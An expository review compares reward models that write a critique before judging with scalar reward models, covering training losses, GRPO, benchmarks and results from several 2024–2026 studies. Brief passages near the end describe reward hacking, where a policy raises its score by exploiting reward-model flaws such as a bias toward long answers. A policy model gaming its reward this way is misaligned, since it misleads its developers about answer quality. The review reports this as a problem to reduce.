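# Reward models that write a critique before judging, compared with reward models that output a single score

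## How the two kinds of reward model work

A reward model is a language model that rates another language model's responses. Developers use the ratings to train that other model or to pick its best answers. They need a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. But people can mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a model fitted to many thousands of these comparisons can then rate responses that no person has seen. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, which is the part of the set-up that supplies rewards. Unlike that environment, a reward model has to be learned from human preferences.

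The two main kinds of reward model start from the same kind of pretrained language model. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number through a small added layer. A generative reward model gives its judgment as text, and the version that has drawn the most attention writes a critique of the response before giving a verdict.

### What the ratings are for

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N selection. A language model generates N answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. No model's weights change. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Verifiers* that the whole gain depends on the scorer, because a correct answer among the N doesn't help if a wrong one scores higher.

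Reinforcement learning uses the ratings to update the weights of the policy, the model that wrote the responses. Two algorithms are common in research on reward models.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and turns each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the scores are 7, 5, 5 and 3, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Doubling all four scores, or adding ten to each, would not change the advantages. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Older methods needed a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

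Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) draws two responses from the current policy and asks a judge which is better. It then updates the policy's weights to increase the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a frozen reference model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* to address a weakness of ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand.

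GRPO needs a score for every response, whereas online DPO needs only a choice between two responses. A scalar model can also provide that choice, because the response with the higher score is preferred. The online DPO trainer described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* accepts either a judge or a reward model.

Training a policy takes time and computing power, so researchers often test a reward model on a fixed set of responses with known labels and count how often it agrees with them. This is its static accuracy. Three benchmarks of this kind matter here:

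- RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher in four categories, which *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) lists with their sizes: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431).
- RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle differences in content and resists differences in style.
- JudgeBench tests how well language models that act as judges rank two responses.

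### A number from an added layer

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Normally, an output layer uses the last token's list to predict the next token. In a scalar reward model, a small linear layer called the scalar head reduces that list to a single number, which is the score. The model reads the prompt and response once to produce it.

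To train the head, and usually the language model beneath it, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, with $r$ as the score, turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

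Here $y_c$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with smaller adjustments as the chosen response's lead grows.

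The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares scores across prompts. This isn't a problem for Best-of-N and GRPO, which compare responses to a single prompt.

Mathematics and code often allow a different kind of label, since a solution can be right or wrong whatever its rivals look like. A discriminative verifier is a scalar model that learns from such labels. It squashes its raw output $z$ into a probability $\hat{p} = \sigma(z)$ that the solution is correct, and its training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

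$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \hat{p} & \text{if the solution is correct} \\ -\log (1 - \hat{p}) & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

The verifier's loss is computed for each solution separately. Suppose the scores from the example above, 1.2 and 0.4, are the raw outputs for a correct and an incorrect solution. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the pair as correctly ordered. The verifier converts the outputs to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.60. Its loss is 0.26 on the correct solution but 0.91 on the incorrect one, because it assigns the incorrect solution a greater than even probability of being correct. Cross-entropy therefore ties each score to the probability that a solution is correct, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores.

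Names in this area are used inconsistently. Lambert notes that some researchers pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The result is still a Bradley-Terry model, even if they call it by one of the names for correctness classifiers. Some verifiers also predict correctness at every token of a solution and then pool the predictions.

### A reward out of text

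A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The text it generates must then be converted into a reward, and there are several ways to do this.

The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to read off the probability of one token. In its plain form, Zhang and colleagues' GenRM takes a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token. A reward of 0.93 carries more information than a bare "Yes" because it also shows how confident the model is. Training uses the usual next-token objective, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

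A model of this kind that outputs only the verdict token is called an answer-only judge, and it is very similar to the discriminative verifier. Both read the solution once and return a number between 0 and 1. If "Yes" and "No" together take up nearly all of the probability, the judge's probability of "Yes" is approximately $\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$, the logistic function of the difference between two raw outputs. The judge relies on vocabulary that the language model learned in pretraining, whereas the verifier's newly added head has to learn its task from scratch.

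A critique-then-verdict judge generates a rationale before the verdict token. This changes the reward from $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$ to $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)$, where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution and $v$ the rationale. Because the judge samples $v$ at random, the reward is also random. One rationale may identify an error that another misses.

A judge can also write out its score as a number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one such judge, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It first generates principles for judging the case, then a critique based on them, and then, by default, a whole number from 1 to 10 for each response. A simple program extracts the numbers from the text.

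Finally, the judge may compare two responses and output "A" or "B". Online DPO can use that choice directly, but GRPO needs a number, and *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to convert the choice into one. The usual method compares each sampled response with a reference response, which the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token, and uses the probability of "A" as the reward. The method *RRC* proposes has the judge compare the sampled responses with one another and rewards each in proportion to its wins, so four responses that the judge ranks consistently get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

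Many users get a generative judge without special training by prompting an off-the-shelf language model with instructions on how to judge, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Training a judge to reason requires either example rationales for it to imitate or a method that works without them, such as GRPO. When GRPO is used this way, the judge is the policy being trained. It writes several rationales for the same case and earns a reward for those that end in the correct verdict, but the procedure does not check the rationale itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained its reasoning judges with this method.

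### One response or two

Pointwise judging scores each response alone, and pairwise judging chooses between two. Bradley-Terry models learn from pairs but score pointwise, because a trained model needs only one response to produce a score. GenRM is also pointwise. DeepSeek-GRM can take in several responses at once, so it doesn't fit the definition exactly, but it gives each response its own score, and Liu and colleagues class it as pointwise.

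They chose this format for its flexibility. A pairwise judge can't evaluate a single response on its own, and it needs many comparisons to rank a larger set. Those comparisons can conflict, as when the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scalar scores can't form such a cycle because numbers always have an order. Wang and colleagues have to repair the cycles by keeping the preferences with the most support and dropping the weakest ones that conflict with them.

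Showing two responses together also makes order bias possible. This is a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, for example by picking whichever comes first. A well-known judge prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to avoid "any position biases", but the model may not comply, and researchers mostly rely on mechanical safeguards. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each sample. Raychev and colleagues have the judge compare every pair in both orders, add up the two verdicts and discard the pair if they cancel. A pair can still pass this filter on a single valid vote, because an unreadable verdict counts as zero.

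Raychev and colleagues also rewarded consistency when training their reasoning judges. A correct verdict earned one point, plus a second if the judge's majority verdict was correct in both orders of the responses. Every correct verdict within a group thus earned the same amount, either one point or two. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any common factor, so the bonus cancelled out almost exactly. For this reason, they don't attribute any of their judges' accuracy to the bonus.

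Voting addresses the error that comes from randomness in the rationale. The judge writes several rationales for the same input, and a program pools the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes", by default over 32 rationales. If three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.08, the third pulls the average down to 0.65. Liu and colleagues add up the written scores instead. Eight samples on a scale of 1 to 10 give totals between 8 and 80, which makes the reward finer and ties rarer. They also train a second, scalar reward model to recognise sound critiques and use it to guide the vote.

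Lambert reports that some users of LLM judges instead set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the judge always outputs its most likely token and its ratings vary less. Voting across repeated runs then adds nothing, because every run would produce the same text.

### Two choices behind one label

Reward models differ in whether the reward comes from a scalar head or from text tokens, and in whether the model writes out any reasoning first. The distinction between "generative" and "scalar" covers both choices, and developers have built all four combinations.

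| | Scalar head | Text token |
|---|---|---|
| **No written reasoning** | Skywork-Reward: one reading, one number | GRAM: outputs only the preference token |
| **Written reasoning first** | Critique-out-Loud: writes a critique, then reads a number from a scalar head | DeepSeek-GRM: writes principles and a critique, then the scores |

Skywork-Reward, an example in Wu's (2025) survey *Sailing by the Stars*, is a conventional scalar model trained on human-labelled preferences. GRAM is an answer-only judge, and Wang and colleagues observe that without the reasoning it produces scalar rewards much as a discriminative model does. GenRM has two versions, one for each cell of the right-hand column.

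Most discussions leave out the mixed cell at the lower left. Its best-known example is the model that Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a similar design for models that handle images as well as text, with one head for the critique and another for the score. Wu and Liu and colleagues both call such models semi-scalar.

Many of the properties attributed to "generative" reward models come from only one of the two choices. Voting over several samples, for example, depends on the written reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that a plain scalar model gains little from repeated sampling because it returns the same number each time, but so does an answer-only judge, whose probability for "Yes" does not change when it is asked again. Critique-out-Loud has a scalar head and can still pool several samples, because each new critique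 can lead to a new number. Order bias comes from showing the model two responses together, not from either choice.

Comparing Skywork-Reward with DeepSeek-GRM therefore changes both things at once, and either could cause a difference in their results. Finding the cause requires comparing neighbours in the table, and even neighbours can differ in ways the table doesn't show. Raychev and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning that all started from the same family of language models and answered in text. But they trained the answer-only judges by direct supervision of the verdict and the reasoning judges by GRPO, and they say that this compares two practical recipes and does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

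## The case for writing a critique before scoring

People who favour critique-then-verdict judges hold that a reward model rates a response better if it first works through it in writing. Their argument has five premises:

1. A scalar reward model has to do all its reasoning in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the model's layers.
2. Some flaws in a response take several steps to find.
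3. Writing a rationale supplies those steps.
4. Sampling more rationales makes the verdict more accurate.
5. People can read the reasons.

A RewardBench problem that Ankner and colleagues reproduce shows why the number of steps matters. The task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The equation is $x = 2/x - 1$, which rearranges to $x^2 + x - 2 = 0$ and has the solutions 1 and −2, so the answer is −2. The rejected solution has the correct equation but a wrong sign in the quadratic formula, which leads to −1. It reads as smoothly as the correct one. A judge can expose the error by substituting −1 into the equation, since $2/(-1) - 1$ is −3, not −1.

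Each step of that check depends on the result of the one before. A scalar model has to complete all the steps within a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a critique can write down intermediate results and use them as input for every later token, so it can do more computation on a difficult case by writing more.

Readable reasons matter to the people who build and use reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, call scalar models opaque because they give no intermediate steps to justify a decision. Wu adds that a critique can include suggestions for improving the response. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) extends this point to agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions. It objects that scoring each action with a number gives the agent no guidance in words on how to repair faulty logic.

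A scalar model scores in one pass by construction, and the check on −1 takes several steps, so neither point needs an experiment. But we can't tell from the architecture how much of such a check a large model can do in one pass, so that has to be tested, as do the other claims. Written steps help only if the judge writes the relevant ones and gets them right. Extra samples help only if their rationales make different mistakes, because voting won't catch an error that all the rationales miss. Readable reasons are useful only if they are sound and the verdict follows from them.

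The argument also implies that critiques should help most on mathematics, code and other tasks that take several steps to check. Any gain has to justify the extra computing time, which increases with every token written.

### An early test: Critique-out-Loud

Ankner and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with Critique-out-Loud, a reward model that writes a critique and then uses a scalar head to produce a score. An ordinary scalar model outputs the same kind of score, so the main difference between the two is the critique.

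They started from Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). For each training prompt, a small Llama model wrote two responses. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then chose the better one and wrote a critique of each. Training had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the 405B model's critiques.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critiques of the same responses, and replace the 405B model's critiques with these.
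3. Add a scalar head and train it, along with the rest of the model, on the prompts, the responses and the self-written critiques.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c, v_c) - r(x, y_r, v_r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

where $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the model's critiques of the chosen and rejected responses. The left-hand term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique added to what the head reads. The right-hand term is the ordinary next-token loss on the critiques, weighted by $\lambda$, and it keeps the model from losing its ability to write them.

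On RewardBench, Critique-out-Loud was 4.65 percentage points more accurate at 8B, and 5.84 points at 70B, than a scalar model trained on the same preferences. Ankner and colleagues then used both kinds of model for Best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, which has 500 prompts that resemble demanding real requests. They measured how often the selected answer beat one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the 405B model as the judge. Critique-out-Loud's win rate was higher than the scalar model's by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. Accuracy and win rate aren't directly comparable, but the benefit was modest for selecting answers, which is one of the things people want a reward model to do.

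Some of Critique-out-Loud's gain could come from its training data rather than from writing a critique before scoring. Both reward models learned from the 405B model's preferences, but only Critique-out-Loud also learned from that model's critiques, which carry far more information than a choice between two responses.

The switch to self-written critiques was essential. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it and trained the head on the 405B model's critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B, and the Best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56. Except on RewardBench at 70B, these losses were larger than the original gains, so the altered model did worse than a plain scalar model. Ankner and colleagues attribute the losses to the head being trained on one model's critiques and then used with another's.

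Voting, which averages the scores from up to sixteen critiques, added little. It improved accuracy only in RewardBench's Reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points at 8B and 0.49 at 70B, and made no difference to Best-of-N. Within that category, the 8B model gained consistently only on problems with responses of one or two sentences. When responses were longer, its accuracy declined with more than eight critiques. If the argument for critiques is right, longer solutions should benefit more, because they have more steps to check.

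### Rewarding the verdict

Critique-out-Loud learned to write critiques by imitation, without any reward for critiques that led to the right score. Since 2025, several groups have added that reward by using GRPO to train judges on the correctness of their verdicts.

This is how Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM and Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a judge of the same name. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a family of judges called Reward Reasoning Models.

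| Judge | What it writes before the verdict | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles for the case, then a critique | +1 if the best response alone gets the highest score, −1 otherwise |
| RM-R1 | For chat, a weighted rubric; for reasoning tasks, its own solution | +1 for the correct choice, −1 otherwise |
| J1 | Free reasoning, often with criteria and a reference answer | 1 for the correct choice, 0 otherwise |
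| Reward Reasoning Models | A long chain of thought | +1 for the correct choice, −1 otherwise |

DeepSeek-GRM can also rate a single response, in which case it earns +1 only if its score matches the label.

The projects prepared their judges for this training differently. Liu and colleagues first sampled critiques from an existing model and fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM on those that led to correct scores, leaving out cases that were too easy. For some samples they put the right answer in the prompt, but the resulting critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues had stronger models such as o3 write about 8,700 rationales that justified the known preference, then trained RM-R1 to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Reward Reasoning Models need no example rationales for judging, but they start from models that had already learned long reasoning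 from DeepSeek-R1, so their reasoning ability doesn't come from the reward alone.

J1's 22,000 training pairs were synthetic and required no human labels. For ordinary user requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse response to the original. For mathematics, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter scheme that gave J1 a reward only if its verdict was correct in both orders of the responses. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses to questions with checkable answers, this raised the share of pairs that the 8B judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

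The rewards in the table differ less than they seem to, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with and without a penalty for wrong verdicts. On RewardBench, accuracy was 85.4 with the penalty and 85.7 without it. On FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs, it was 42.0 with the penalty and 48.3 without it. If they used GRPO's standard normalisation, both versions had the same training signal and the gap is due to chance. Differences of a few points on small benchmarks are therefore weak evidence.

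### Judges that answer at once

The most direct evidence that written steps matter comes from *Reward Reasoning Model*. It compares each judge with DirectJudge, a model with the same base and the same training data that gives its verdict immediately. The RewardBench accuracies at 32 billion parameters were:

| Category | DirectJudge | Reward Reasoning Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 85.1 | 81.1 |
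| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

The overall difference of 0.8 points combines a large gain in one category with a substantial loss in another. Writing a critique before judging reduced the error rate on Reasoning from 9.1% to 1.7%, as expected from the argument for critiques, but lowered the Chat Hard score by 4 points. Among the 7B judges, it similarly raised the Reasoning score by 10.5 points and lowered the Safety score by 4.8. However, forcing DirectJudge to answer immediately may have put it at a disadvantage, because its base model had learned to reason at length first.

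RM-R1's results follow a different pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RM-R1's 32B base model to output only the correct choice, then compared it with RM-R1 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, another benchmark for reward models. RM-R1 averaged 81.2 and the answer-only judge 77.4, with gains of 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. Chen and colleagues consider RM-Bench the most reasoning-intensive of the three, so if the argument held, the gain should have been largest there, but it was largest on RMB.

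The judges in this comparison also differ in training, because RM-R1 had reinforcement learning and the answer-only judge didn't. In a second pair, both judges had only supervised training on the same 9,000 or so cases, and the one that wrote rationales averaged 79.2, against 76.6 for the other. But it learned from rationales written by stronger models. Chen and colleagues partly tested whether that exposure explained the advantage by training a model on those rationales, then fine-tuning it on the full data to answer without writing one. It averaged 77.8, only slightly better than the judge that had never seen a rationale, so exposure to the rationales alone doesn't explain most of RM-R1's advantage.

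When Liu and colleagues removed the principles from DeepSeek-GRM but kept the critique, its average accuracy across benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. They had also trained a Bradley-Terry scalar model from the same base, on as much of the same data as it could use, and it averaged 68.6. DeepSeek-GRM therefore beat the scalar model only when it used principles. Even then, it did worse on PPE Correctness, scoring 59.8 against the scalar model's 66.7. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for critiques, because several steps of checking should help most on questions with checkable answers.

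An earlier test suggests that criteria help only when they are good. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before rating the Chat Hard pairs, its accuracy barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%. It rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to correct ratings. The weaker Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. But the filter used the correct answers, so the filtered results show how much well-chosen principles could help a judge that had no way of selecting them itself.

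### More samples and longer rationales

Voting appears to improve DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy a good deal. Its average accuracy was 67.9 with one sampled rationale, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Liu and colleagues rebuilt Critique-out-Loud on the same base model, and eight samples raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. They attribute the small gain to the scalar head, which gave nearly the same number even when the critique changed a lot.

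Much of DeepSeek-GRM's gain from voting only recovers accuracy lost to random sampling. With a single rationale, the model scored 69.9 when it always chose its most likely next token, 2 points more than when it sampled at random. Eight votes add 0.7 points to the 69.9, and 32 votes add 1.1.

Filtering the rationales before the vote improved accuracy more. DeepSeek-GRM uses a scalar model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, to rate the sampled rationales. When the vote counted only the top-rated half, accuracy with 32 samples reached 72.8. DeepSeek-GRM's best result therefore depends on both a model that writes critiques and a model that outputs a single score.

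Whitehouse and colleagues found that drawing 32 samples helped their pointwise judge much more than their pairwise one. On the full PPE benchmark, which adds human preferences to the checkable questions, it raised the 70B pairwise J1 from 69.6 to 70.4 and the pointwise version from 57.8 to 70.0. Ties probably explain most of the pointwise gain. On PPE Correctness, a single rating gave both responses the same score in 13.7% of pairs, and a tie counts as a failure. Averaging 32 scores broke most of these ties, and accuracy rose by 9.8 points. That is less than the share of ties, so finer scores could account for the whole increase even if the reasoning did not improve.

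A judge can also use extra computation to write one longer rationale. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14B judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that average accuracy rose with the limit. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports the same trend on RewardBench at three model sizes.

A long rationale doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that writes long chains of thought, on 300 RewardBench cases. It did worse than a smaller judge that they had fine-tuned on critiques. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, the judges that improved with longer rationales had all been trained to judge.

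### Reasons that people can read

Ankner and colleagues print the critiques for two randomly chosen RewardBench examples, one of which is the reciprocal problem. The 8B model's critique of the wrong solution omits the sign error. It describes 2 and −1 as both valid, then states that 2 fails the original equation and that −1 is therefore the only valid solution. It recommends checking −1 against the equation but doesn't include the check.

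The model still ranked the two solutions correctly, with a score of −0.0149 for the wrong one and 0.0027 for the right one. Its scalar head takes both the response and the critique as input, so it can rank solutions correctly even when a critique is wrong. A person who relied on the critique would have accepted the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with reinforcement learning but without example rationales preferred the longer list because it was comprehensive and clear. RM-R1 wrote a rubric that gave accuracy 40% of the weight, then chose the shorter list on the ground that the longer one included items, such as vision loss, that aren't typical of the disease. A reader can check that reason, whereas a scalar score would have come without one. The reason is open to doubt, because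 sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

The rewards in the table depend only on the verdict, so a rationale that reaches the correct verdict through a false claim gets the same reward as a sound one. For this reason, some later work, such as *EnGRICH* (2026), uses human critiques to train the judge.

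## The case for a single scalar score

Scalar reward models are the older design. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a different approach but notes that scalar models are still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. One argument for them is that they learn the quantity that the policy's training will use. GRPO relies on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts exactly those differences.

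A pairwise judge is trained to choose between two responses, but reinforcement learning then requires it to score them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think this mismatch explains why generative models improved reinforcement learning only marginally, even though they ranked responses much better than scalar models did. The mismatch comes from pairwise judging rather than from text output itself. GenRM, for example, answers in text but uses the same probability in training and as its reward.

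A scalar score is also repeatable, and because it is nearly continuous, it avoids the frequent ties of J1's pointwise judge. But a scalar model that overrates long answers will do so every time, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to exploit that.

Scoring also takes little compute because it needs only a single forward pass. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) equates this to generating one token, compared with hundreds for a judge that writes a comparison first.

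Supporters of scalar models argue that weak results often come from poor preference data, not the scalar head. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite an earlier test on Chat Hard, where Llama-3-70B reward models trained on any of three older datasets scored no more than 60%. The same base model scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, a smaller set of carefully collected ratings.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

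Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, make the fullest case that data is the bottleneck. They trained scalar models in the same way on each of nearly 40 public preference datasets. The models' average scores across seven benchmarks ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. Some of that spread reflects the datasets' size and subject, since a few cover only code or mathematics. But training on all of them together gave 68.9, slightly less than the best one alone, so more data of the same quality didn't help.

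Liu, Zeng and colleagues built SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The researchers combined human checking with automatic labelling in two stages to find the useful pairs.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a scalar model on pairs labelled by language models (the "silver" data) and test it on pairs verified by people (the "gold" data).
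2. Search the unverified pool for pairs that resemble those the model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.
4. Add the new labels, along with new human ones, to the silver and gold data.

The number of similar pairs the search retrieves for a gold pair depends on $p$, the probability that the scalar model gives to the correct choice. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the search retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.95$. Most of the new labels therefore go where the model is weakest.

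Before human annotators chose the response they preferred in each pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge the case. The annotators corrected these descriptions, checked facts with a search engine and had a language model run any code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

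The second stage used no human labour. The best scalar model from the first stage checked the existing label of each remaining pair, and language models reviewed the cases where it disagreed. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with either the first-stage model or the language models, and also with another scalar model trained only on human-verified pairs.

The filter kept about 26 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used them to train seven scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama and Qwen3, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They also trained an experimental eighth model on these pairs and on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversed labels, compared with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept.

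An experiment on an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, tested whether quality or quantity mattered more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought no improvement. Adding curated pairs raised the average score steadily, with the largest gains in the second stage. An 8B model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

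Other tests, limited to the first round, compared ways of curating the data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. It would be easy to conclude that people are better labellers, but a further comparison of annotation methods points elsewhere:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
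| The same, plus the descriptions written by a language model | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

Labels from people alone helped almost as little as labels from language models alone, so the benefit came mainly from combining the two. This complicates the use of Skywork-Reward-V2 as evidence against written reasoning. The model writes nothing when it scores a response, but its labellers included o4-mini and other models that reason at length before answering, so some of the reasoning took place before training.

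The ablations also keep the scalar head fixed and vary only the data. They show that better labels can greatly improve a scalar model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't train a critique-then-verdict judge, so the ablations don't show whether one would have gained as much from the same pairs.

### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained both critique-writing and scalar reward models on the same responses, although their main question was about scalar models. A scalar model can learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss or from ratings through regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the human rating. Developers could not compare the two methods fairly because each public dataset contained only one kind of label.

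The HelpSteer2 dataset already rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added comparisons of the same responses. At least three annotators usually compared each pair, recorded whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. The researchers then removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, leaving 6,766 for training.

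The comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. To use the strength of a preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

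A strong preference thus has up to three times the influence of a weak one. They also trained judges on the written justifications, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base for every model. These are the RewardBench accuracies:

| Model | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 96.0 |
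| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Answer-only judge | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Judge that writes a justification first | 88.1 | 84.9 |

Regression and weighted Bradley-Terry training performed about equally well, and using one after the other worked better than either alone. Extrapolating the change in model weights between the two steps brought the best model's score to 94.1.

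The judges did worse than every scalar model, and worse still when they wrote a justification. The drop was largest on Reasoning, where critiques should help most if the argument for them is right. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that choosing between two responses is harder than scoring one, because the judge implicitly has to score both and then compare them. They also warn that their dataset was small and general, with free-form justifications.

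Later results support that warning. The judge in this test learned by imitating human explanations and was not rewarded for reaching the right verdict. Reward Reasoning Models, which were rewarded for correct verdicts, did far better on the same category. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence against training judges only to imitate explanations than against written reasoning in general.

### Two heads on one model

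Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a reward model on comparisons and ratings at the same time to reduce reward hacking. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. They reason that it is harder for a policy to exploit flaws in the scores for several attributes at once than in a single overall score.

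Their model has two linear heads on one language model. The preference head, $w_S$, outputs the usual scalar score, and the attribute head, $w_M$, predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The loss adds the Bradley-Terry and regression terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_c - f_r)\big) + \lVert w_M^\top f_m - a \rVert^2$$

$f_c$ and $f_r$ are the lists of numbers that the language model computes for a chosen and a rejected response, $f_m$ is the list for a rated response, and $a$ contains its ratings. Both terms update the shared language model, so the data for each head can improve the other. The comparisons and the ratings don't need to cover the same responses, and scoring still takes one forward pass.

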